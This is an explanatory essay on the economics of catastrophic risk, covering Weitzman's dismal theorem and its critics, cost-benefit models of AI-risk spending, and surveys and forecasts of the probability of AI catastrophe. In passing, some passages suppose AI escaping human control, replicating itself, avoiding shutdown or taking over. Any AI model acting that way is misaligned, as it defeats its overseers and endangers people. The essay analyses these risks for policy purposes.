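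*Planetary Solvency* (2025), a report by the University of Exeter and the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body, proposed managing climate risk the way insurers manage their own risk of insolvency. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, so they plan for a bad outcome instead of an average one. The report warned that, by this standard, the world economy could lose half its GDP between 2070 and 2090 without prompt action.

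Its risk matrix, a table that matches dangers with their consequences, pairs warming of 3°C or more by 2050 with more than 4 billion deaths. This number is a category on a severity scale, and no model shows how so many people would die. It is more than 4,000 times the number of extreme-weather deaths that Germanwatch counted over three decades. To reach 3°C by 2050, the planet would have to warm by about 0.6°C per decade from its 2025 level, more than twice the recent pace.

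The principle behind the report is sound, since an insurer that planned only for average years would soon fail. But insurers estimate their worst year in 200 from many past claims, and the actuaries had no past cases of a society at 3°C of warming. DICE gives a loss of 3% of GDP at that temperature, and nothing observed so far rules out either that figure or one several times as large. Losing half of GDP and billions of lives would require something more, such as a worldwide failure of food supplies, and the report does not estimate how likely that is.

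### Is climate change an existential risk?

The evidence that climate change could directly cause human extinction is weak. People cannot survive for long when heat and humidity stop the body from cooling itself. Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An Adaptability Limit to Climate Change Due to Heat Stress*, calculated that such conditions would begin to appear at about 7°C of global warming and would cover the areas where most people now live at 11–12°C. Later experiments suggest that people reach this limit in somewhat milder conditions, but cooler regions would still be habitable.

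Warming on that scale would need far higher emissions than current policies imply, a climate sensitivity well outside the IPCC's range, or both. It would also take a long time, giving people some chance to respond. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord judged the existential risk from climate change to be about 1 in 1,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 10 for AI. The IPCC's reports of 2021 and 2022 give no probability of human extinction.

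An indirect route is more plausible but much harder to quantify. Warming might contribute to a war between nuclear powers, for example by making food or water scarce. Mach and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a Risk Factor for Armed Conflict*, asked 11 experts how much climate had affected organised armed conflict within countries over the previous century. The experts' best estimates ranged from 3% to 20% of the risk, and they ranked other causes, such as poverty and weak government, well above climate. Those conflicts are mostly civil wars, so the estimates are of little help in judging the risk of a war between great powers.

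Researchers can't rule out a global climate catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people, which is easier to imagine than extinction. Whether it would be existential depends on whether the survivors could recover. People have rebuilt after famines, plagues and the fall of empires, but in a climate much like the one in which farming had developed. Weitzman cites calculations that about 40% of the peak increase in atmospheric CO2 would remain a thousand years after emissions stopped, so the survivors would have to rebuild in a climate that no farming society has known.

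## Does cost-benefit analysis work when the possible loss has no limit?

To weigh a policy's costs against its benefits under uncertainty, economists multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. This works well for flood defences, because even the worst flood destroys a limited amount of property. It is much less clear that the method works for a climate in which survivors could not rebuild, or for an AI that killed everyone. Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem implies that for some catastrophes the sum has no finite value. Other economists have since looked for a defensible finite value.

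### How the answer becomes infinite

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, started from a standard formula for wellbeing, utility with constant relative risk aversion:

U(C) = C^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

The value of one more unit of consumption, called marginal utility, is C^(−γ), where C is consumption and γ is risk aversion, as in Lucas's calculation. If γ is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of it. As consumption approaches zero, marginal utility grows without limit.

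Now set today's consumption at 1, and let C be consumption about two centuries from now, after any climate damage. The amount people today would give up to guarantee one small extra unit in that future is

P = β · E[C^(−γ)]

where β is the weight they give to future wellbeing and E is the average over possible futures. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation σ. The price is then finite:

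P = β · exp(−γμ + ½γ²σ²)

For example, let β be 1, γ be 2 and μ be 1, so that the typical future generation is 2.7 times as rich as people are now. If σ is 0.5, the price is 0.22 units of today's consumption. If σ is 1, it is exactly one unit. Uncertainty raises the price because an extra unit is worth much more in futures where people are poor.

But researchers don't know σ and have to estimate it from limited evidence. Weitzman treats each scientific or economic study as roughly one observation. Because the spread is uncertain, they have to average over many bell curves, some of them very wide. Suppose σ is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The chance of ending up at least 6 units below the mean is about one in a billion with the narrow curve and 2.3% with the wide one, so the average is above 1%. With standard assumptions, averaging over every possible σ turns the normal distribution into a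 Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has much fatter tails.

The fat tail makes the price infinite. With ten degrees of freedom, or about eleven observations, an outcome 40 units below the mean is roughly 2,000 times less likely than one 20 units below it. But if γ is 2, marginal utility is e^40 times as high, or more than 200 million billion times. Probability times marginal utility keeps growing further down the tail, so average marginal utility has no limit. With a normal distribution and a σ of 1, the same step makes the outcome e^600 times less likely, which outweighs the rise in marginal utility and keeps the average finite.

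With more data, the problem arises further down the tail but never disappears. The economist John Geweke published the Student-t example in 2001, and Weitzman extended it to a wide range of distributions whose spread is unknown. His mathematics is sound, but on this scale, 20 units below the mean is about two billionths of typical consumption. Everyone would have starved long before consumption fell that far, so the infinity comes from futures in which nobody could be alive.

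### Where should the tail be cut off?

Weitzman did not conclude that people should spend everything they have on preventing climate change. He set a floor under consumption, a starvation level below which people die, and derived it from what people would pay to avoid death. Let V be the payment per unit of risk, in multiples of a year's consumption. If γ is 2, the floor is 1/(1+V), and the largest share of consumption that people would give up to remove a probability q of catastrophe is

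w = qV / (1 + qV)

For an individual's death, Weitzman put V at about 100. He thought it would be much higher for the end of civilisation, but he had no way to measure it. The amount people would give up to avoid catastrophe is no longer infinite, but it depends mostly on this unknown value. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.5%, they would give up a third of their consumption when V is 100, 83% when it is 1,000 and 98% when it is 10,000.

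A simpler model shows the effect of the cut-off more directly. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, supposed that T degrees of warming reduce consumption to 1/(1+T) of its normal level. This is far harsher than the usual damage functions. He compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 10°C is 0.7% with the thin tail and 4.1% with the fat one. He then stopped marginal utility from rising once consumption fell below a chosen floor. If γ is 2 and there is no growth or discounting, his formulas give these prices for one sure unit of future consumption:

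| Floor, as a share of normal consumption | Warming at which consumption reaches the floor | Price with a thin tail | Price with a fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9°C | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 5% | 19°C | 13.0 | 20.1 |
| 1% | 99°C | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 0.1% | 999°C | 13.0 | 298 |
| No floor | None | 13.0 | Infinite |

Lowering the floor from 10% to 0.1% raises the price 25-fold with the fat tail but hardly changes it with the thin tail. The table's lower rows describe warming far beyond anything in climate science, so it is a poor guide to the true price. But it does show that when an analyst leaves out the worst outcomes without saying so, that choice determines much of the answer.

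### The critics and Weitzman's replies

Pindyck rejects the premise that marginal utility can be infinite. He argues that it should become very large as people approach starvation, perhaps as large as the value of a life or a multiple of it. If marginal utility has any upper limit, a fat tail no longer implies infinite spending, and a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one, as in the first row of the table. Raising the average warming in the thin-tailed distribution from 2°C to 3°C lifts its price at the 5% floor to about 25, which is also above the fat-tailed figure.

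Weitzman (2011) partly concedes such criticism in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He agrees that a fat tail for temperature is not enough by itself, because the tail that matters is that of the total loss of wellbeing, which also depends on damage, risk aversion and discounting. He and Pindyck still disagree about the upper limit. Pindyck is content to choose one and calculate, but Weitzman objects that nobody has good grounds for choosing it.

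William Nordhaus disputed several premises of the dismal theorem. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concluded that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive to cover a wide range of uncertain situations. In a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he gave the example of an asteroid that could be deflected for $10 trillion. With Weitzman's utility function, society would pay that sum however small the chance of a collision, even if it were 10^(−1,000,000). People don't behave like this, and it is hard to argue that they should.

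Nordhaus also questioned the fat tail. He used Antarctic ice cores to argue that the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide could safely be assumed not to exceed about 12°C. He then examined economic data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. In those data, 11% of ten-year periods contained a fall in output per person of at least 15%, and 1.1% contained a fall of more than half. The sizes of these disasters roughly followed a power law. In his simplified version of the theorem, expected marginal utility is infinite only if γ is at least one more than the power law's exponent. He estimated the exponent at about 4.2 for all the disasters, so γ would have to be at least 5.2, which is above the usual range.

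This evidence is less reassuring for the largest disasters. For falls of more than 70%, the estimated exponent was only about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, so a γ of 3.4 would be enough. The most extreme of those observations all came from Liberia, which could trade with the rest of the world and eventually recover with its help. That would not be possible after a global collapse.

Weitzman (2009) answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that removing the infinity leaves an uncomfortably large number, whose size depends on how the infinity was removed. Nordhaus had used constant relative risk aversion in his own climate models, so Weitzman wrote that by objecting to it Nordhaus was "making my case for me" that the results depend on arbitrary choices. A limit on temperature would not help much either, because wellbeing could still collapse below that limit.

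Nordhaus also argued that governments could wait, learn how bad warming was likely to be and then change policy. Weitzman thought this relied too much on faith, since roughly a third of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there a century later. The evidence on temperature has since shifted in Nordhaus's favour. Weitzman's 2009 paper assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries, which is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's current range for climate sensitivity. But economists still have no observations that could settle how much damage even 5°C would do.

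Antony Millner (2013) reviewed these objections in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*. He thought an extended version of the theorem could withstand the objections to the fat tail and to its relevance to policy, but not the objection to the utility function. Economists chose that function for its convenience at ordinary levels of consumption, which is no reason to trust it when consumption is near zero. Replacing it raises an ethical question, because someone has to decide how bad a catastrophe is for society as a whole. Millner showed that some rules for combining people's wellbeing make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even if it is only finitely bad for each person. Weitzman's own floor already limits the loss, so their disagreement is about how to set that limit.

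John Horowitz and Andreas Lange (2014), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis under Uncertainty*, pointed out that the infinite quantity, P, is the price of the first tiny unit of consumption guaranteed to the future, not of a large transfer. Once people have set aside any amount that is sure to survive, future consumption can't fall to zero, so the price of the next unit is finite.

Suppose there is a one in a million chance that future consumption will be zero, and that otherwise it will be the same as today's. With a γ of 2 and no discounting, the first unit put aside is infinitely valuable, but the best total to put aside is only about 0.6% of consumption. An infinite price therefore need not mean unlimited spending. Weitzman had chosen P for simplicity and maintained that other measures, such as the willingness to pay to avoid the uncertainty, gave similar results. The answer from Horowitz and Lange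 also depends on a store of goods that no catastrophe can reach, which may not exist after a collapse of farming or a hostile takeover by AI.

Few economists now take the infinite loss literally, but unlikely extreme outcomes still matter when the loss is finite. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) attributes around half or more of the expected loss of wellbeing from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5% or less. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, the published version of his critique, Nordhaus (2011) found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis should apply. Weitzman wanted analysts to keep doing the calculations and report how much the results change with the assumptions about extremes.

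### Putting a price on a small risk of death

Human extinction is in one respect simpler to analyze than a fat tail of climate damage, because the loss can't get worse once everyone is dead. The expected loss is therefore the probability of extinction multiplied by the value of what would be lost. Economists usually estimate part of that value from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for a small reduction in their risk of death divided by the size of that reduction.

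Much of the evidence on the value of a statistical life comes from wages in dangerous jobs. If workers accept a 1 in 10,000 higher chance of dying each year for an extra $1,000 in annual pay, 10,000 of them would together receive an extra $10 million for one expected death. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. This figure describes how people trade money against small risks, so using it doesn't require believing that a particular person's life is worth $10 million.

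If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of American GDP per head, so most people could pay it only over many years. The calculation also becomes less reliable as the risk grows. It implies that a person would pay $5 million to remove a 50% chance of death, but very few people have that much. Weitzman's formula for w allows for this, since w cannot exceed 100%.

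The value of a statistical life also rises with income, so a figure from the United States would be far too high for most of the world if it is meant to reflect what people can pay. The measure leaves out much of what makes extinction different from other deaths, because a worker who accepts a risky job expects family, friends and country to carry on. No comparable market shows what people would pay to prevent everyone from dying at once.

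### How much would it be worth spending on AI risk?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in 2020 to reduce a roughly 0.3% risk of death from Covid-19. Many AI experts think the risk from AI over the coming decade is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

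This comparison leaves out whether the spending would lower the risk. Jones therefore built a model in which it does, but each additional dollar lowers the risk by less. In most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even if future generations were given no weight. In his baseline, the best amount was above 8%.

Whether spending is worthwhile depends on how much of the risk it removes. Suppose an American earns $90,000 a year, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, and removing all of that risk is worth $100,000. Spending 1% of income for ten years costs $9,000, so it pays for itself if it removes at least 9% of the risk, lowering it from 1% to 0.91% or less. Spending 8% for ten years costs $72,000 and would have to remove at least 72% of the risk.

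The best amount does not simply rise with effectiveness:

| Share of the remaining risk removed by each 1% of income | Best amount to spend each year |
|---|---|
| 5% | Nothing |
| 10% | 1.5% of income |
| 50% | 2.9% of income |
| 99% | 0.9% of income |

The case for a very large budget is strongest when spending is moderately effective, because spending that hardly works isn't worth the money, and if it works extremely well, a little is enough. Researchers have very little evidence of how effective AI safety work is. They can show that a training method makes a model deceive its users less often, but not how much this lowers the probability of extinction. Jones's conclusion that the best budget is probably at least 1% is fairly persuasive because it holds under many different assumptions. The 8% figure depends much more on the particular assumptions he chose.

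### Why catastrophes cannot be assessed one at a time

Weitzman's 2009 paper listed perhaps half a dozen other possible catastrophes, including pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems", though he thought climate change was the most worrying. If each justified spending a tenth of GDP, the total would soon be unaffordable. Pindyck imagined 12 such catastrophes, which would together require 120% of GDP.

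When there are several possible catastrophes, the value of preventing one depends on the others in two ways. The others make the future poorer on average, so avoiding a further loss is worth more. But paying to prevent them leaves people with less to spend now on preventing the next one. Pindyck expected the second effect to be larger unless there were only a few catastrophes.

Ian Martin and Pindyck worked out the consequences in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), for disasters that permanently destroy part of consumption. Let w_i be the share of consumption that people would give up to prevent catastrophe i alone, and w the share they would give up to prevent all of them. If γ is 2, the two are related by

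1/(1−w) − 1 = Σ [1/(1−w_i) − 1]

Society would give up 10% of its consumption to prevent any one of Pindyck's 12 catastrophes alone, but only about 57% to prevent them all. Suppose that preventing each one costs 8% of whatever consumption remains. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because 8% is less than 10%. But preventing all 12 would cost 63% of consumption, more than the 57% society would give up, so it would be worse than preventing none. The best choice is to prevent only three.

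Extinction risks behave differently because a species can go extinct only once. If humanity faces three independent dangers, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of causing extinction, it can expect to survive for about 333 more years. Removing one danger adds about 167 years, and removing a second adds another 500. Preventing an AI catastrophe is therefore worth more if people also prevent engineered pandemics, provided they can afford both. A government that assessed the two separately could undervalue each.

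### Discounting and people not yet born

Most of the loss from climate change or extinction would come far in the future, so the result also depends on how much the future counts. Economists often set the discount rate for consumption with a formula named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + γg

Here ρ is the discount rate for wellbeing, as in Leigh's formula, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The second term is there because an extra dollar matters less to richer people.

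In the review of climate economics he led for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern used a ρ of 0.1%, a γ of 1 and growth of about 1.3%, which makes r about 1.4%. Nordhaus preferred a rate of about 5.5%, closer to the returns people earn on investments. Preventing $1 trillion of damage in 200 years is worth about $62 billion today at Stern's rate, but only about $22 million at Nordhaus's, almost 3,000 times less.

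Weitzman pointed out that when the right discount rate is uncertain, the lower possible rates matter more over long periods. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A dollar received in 200 years is worth about 14 cents today at 1% and almost nothing at 7%. The average is about 7 cents, equivalent to a rate of 1.35%, rather than the 4% average of the two rates.

In the dismal theorem, discounting makes no difference, because an infinite loss multiplied by any positive weight is still infinite. If the loss has a limit, discounting matters. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) put fat-tailed distributions into a climate model and found that the results depended strongly on the tail, but that the weight on the future could still matter. One reason is that the highest temperatures would take a very long time to arrive because the ocean absorbs so much heat, as Stand-Up Economist's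 *Climate change fat tails my paper with Gerard Roe* points out.

Much of the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus doesn't apply to extinction. Growth makes an extra dollar less valuable to future people, but it doesn't make their survival less valuable, so only ρ discounts the wellbeing they would lose. The choice of ρ matters a great deal if future people count. Suppose everyone alive has 40 more years to live, and each later generation is as large and as well off as this one. Counting future people too makes the loss from extinction 1.8 times as large if ρ is 2%, but about 25 times as large if ρ is 0.1%.

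The risk of extinction has the same effect as raising ρ, because people who may never exist have less expected wellbeing to lose. With a yearly extinction risk of 0.18%, roughly Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk, the factor of 25 falls to about 9. Lowering the overall risk therefore raises the value of preventing any particular extinction.

Whether future people should count at all is an ethical question. Some philosophers hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who are never born have no lives to go badly. On this view, the loss from extinction falls on the living, and the value of a statistical life partly measures that loss. Others think the loss of all future lives is the main reason extinction would be worse than other disasters. Millner suspected that the usual welfare formulas were unsuited to catastrophes that change the size of the population,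 because they were built to compare richer and poorer futures with the same people in them.

### Growth against survival

AI differs from climate change because the same technology that might cause extinction might also make people far richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how long a society should use such a technology. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. A year of life is initially worth about six years of consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. The value of a year of life rises as people grow richer, and they should stop using AI when it reaches ten years of consumption.

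If γ is 1, people should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen about 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. The results also depend heavily on the assumed danger. At a yearly risk of 2%, the cost would be 12% of consumption, and people should never start with either value of γ.

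Unlimited gains can cause a similar problem to Weitzman's unlimited losses. With a γ of 1, wellbeing rises without limit as consumption grows, so a large enough gain could justify almost any risk of extinction. With a γ of 2 and Jones's starting values, even unlimited consumption would raise yearly wellbeing by only a sixth, and people should accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction to get it. Jones found that they might accept a much higher risk if AI also cured diseases and lengthened lives, because they would then be risking years of life to gain more years of life.

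In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare several possible futures instead of assuming a constant yearly danger. P(doom) is an informal term for the probability a person gives to AI causing extinction or a comparable disaster. Growiec and Prettner conclude that even a low probability of extinction justifies large investments in AI safety, and that in some cases people would do better not to develop the most capable systems at all. These results depend on the values they choose for the probability of each future, the quality of life in it and how far safety spending could shift the odds. Because p(doom) is an input, their model can be used to work out which policy follows from a given value but not to check whether that value is correct.

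Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner view growth more favourably in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026). Suppose people must pass through a dangerous stage of technology with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is 9.5%, but developing twice as fast would shorten it to 50 years and reduce the total to 4.9%. Richer people also gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they have reason to spend more on safety. With good policy, the yearly risk can therefore rise at first and later fall.

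Their model needs assumptions about how the risk of catastrophe depends on technology and safety spending, but not an agreed probability. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero quickly enough. A constant risk of 0.2% a year makes eventual extinction certain, whereas a risk that starts at 0.2% and halves every 50 years leaves an 87% chance of surviving forever.

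Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their conclusion would reverse if policy were bad enough or if acceleration itself were dangerous enough. Faster growth helps most when the danger comes from spending time at a vulnerable stage, such as the period when nuclear weapons exist without reliable controls. If most of the danger from AI comes from a single step, such as building the first system able to escape human control, reaching that step sooner doesn't make it safer, and may make it more dangerous by leaving less time for safety research.

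## What do published probabilities of AI catastrophe measure?

Growiec and Prettner's model needs a value for p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gives 10–20%. If a life is worth $10 million, as in the earlier examples, removing the risk is worth at most $1,000 per person by LeCun's estimate and at least $1 million by Hinton's.

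Part of the disagreement comes from what people mean by "doom". It can mean extinction, a permanent loss of human control or the death of a large part of humanity, and some studies set the threshold much lower. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Another panel of experts put the chance of AI killing 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2030 at 0.3%. Both panels could be right, because a cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone.

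### Months of argument, few changes of mind

The most elaborate attempt to reconcile such estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts, many of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or disease, and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants read each other's reasons and could earn money by being persuasive, but few changed their minds. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and the median superforecaster 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

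The two groups differed in more than their expertise. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement gives existential risk a high priority. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who were willing to spend months on the subject may have been more worried than those who weren't.

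The format of the question can matter even more. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction a probability about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than in percentages. The odds version also included examples of very rare events, which probably explains part of the difference. The format should affect people who work with probabilities less, but the tournament did not test this.

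In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading and arguing. The institute reported that the median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap.

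The participants also looked for questions answerable by 2030 that might reduce the two sides' disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find dangerous abilities such as replicating without human help and avoiding shutdown. Based on the participants' forecasts, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

No single question could do much better, because if a person's beliefs are consistent, her present estimate equals the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% can therefore give at most a 0.6% chance to any discovery that would raise it to 20%, since 0.6% of 20% is 0.12%.

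The two groups made similar forecasts for the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in that time, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Both groups also thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Much of the gap between their forecasts for 2100 therefore seems to be a disagreement about how quickly AI's effects will arrive.

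### The latest surveys

AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It collected answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

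The best-known question concerns the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It sets no deadline. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. A quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter 25% or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The median then doubled to 10%, although the mean rose by only two points, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Across the three versions of the question in the latest round, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If one respondent in fifty had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%.

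Some of the answers also contradict each other. In 2023, the median answer to a version limited to catastrophes caused by human inability to control AI was 10%, twice the median for the general question, which includes those catastrophes. In the latest round, researchers forecast a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the same chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2098. Different respondents may have understood the questions differently, but careful forecasts would not differ by 56 years.

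The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, defines catastrophe more precisely, as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In Wave 9 (19 May to 10 June 2026), the institute asked about two scenarios for 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of catastrophe by 2100 as 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress, and 5% without assuming either scenario.

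| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 11 concerned participants | 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| 11 sceptics | 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
| 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |
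| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | Death of more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 5% |

These rows don't form a trend, since the event being predicted, the deadline and the kind of respondent all change. The choice of respondents alone can change the result severalfold. Attendees at a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and other experts. Three mathematics professors from one university gave 60–80%, others thought the risk was low, and others said too little was known to estimate it.

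AI Impacts' low response rate raises the same concern. AI Impacts checked for differences in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. Such checks can compare response rates across countries or career stages, but they can't measure how worried the nonrespondents were. Staff at the leading AI companies are also probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less than they used to.

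Researchers can consider a catastrophe possible without thinking about it much. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. Researchers also disagree on policy. In the latest AI Impacts round, 34% of respondents were most optimistic about a faster pace of development and another 34% about a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

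### Why nobody can score the forecasts

Economists know how badly forecasters predict recessions because they can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score,

(p − x)²

where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 30% chance of recession scores 0.09 if none comes and 0.49 if one does. A single score reveals little, but over many forecasts a careful forecaster will beat a careless one.

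Suppose the 20% and 0.12% from the 2023 project were forecasts of extinction by 2100. If humanity survived, the first would score 0.04 and the second almost zero. If humanity died out, no one could score them. The lower forecast would therefore score better whenever a comparison was possible, even if it had been reckless. Survival would also be only weak evidence for the lower forecast. The sceptics gave survival a 99.88% chance and the concerned group 80%, so it would favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1.

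The tournament's organisers tried to address this by also testing how well participants could predict each other's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. The method has worked for shorter-term forecasts, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. But if nearly everyone in a group makes the same mistake, predicting the group's answers well doesn't show that a participant's own forecast is accurate.

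Short-run forecasts can be checked against outcomes, and this is now possible for some of the tournament's. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours the experts, who had given it almost four times the probability that superforecasters did, though both groups had thought it very unlikely.

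Other AI forecasts have also missed. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI an anomaly because methods that work well in other fields keep failing there. One example is a forecast from summer 2026 of a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, during the year.

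These errors matter for the risk of catastrophe because the expert panel considers rapid progress about five times as dangerous as slow progress. Someone who had given most weight to the slow scenario now has reason to raise her estimate. But by the panel's figures, even certainty about rapid progress would raise the estimate only from 5% to 10%. The Olympiad is also evidence only about what AI will be able to do, which is a separate question from whether people will keep control of it.

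Forecasters with good records disagree about that too. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* pointed out that Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record on short-run questions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) by 2100 at 25%. This figure should be higher than the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, because a takeover need not kill everyone, but the difference in definitions is unlikely to explain a 65-fold gap. A good record shows that forecasters gather evidence well and aren't overconfident about events like elections or wars, but not whether they can weigh arguments about a kind of system nobody has built.

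### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not use these probabilities at all. They reason that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons a sceptic could accept, and that a forecaster can draw such reasons only from past cases, a theory or her own track record. They don't generally object to assigning probabilities to unique events. They reposted the essay in 2026, when they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

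Estimating a probability from past cases requires a reference class, a set of comparable events. An insurer can choose among several sets of drivers, and the choice may change the estimated risk of an accident by perhaps 20%. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

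A forecaster who has no reference class could use a well-tested theory instead. Astronomers have one for asteroids, and they use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests. AI researchers have compared the computing power of machines with that of the brain, but this relies on guesses about the brain and doesn't cover loss of control.

The remaining evidence is the forecaster's own record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could reveal a tendency to overestimate the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they predict, but one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that reliably showing the other to be better would take about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score.

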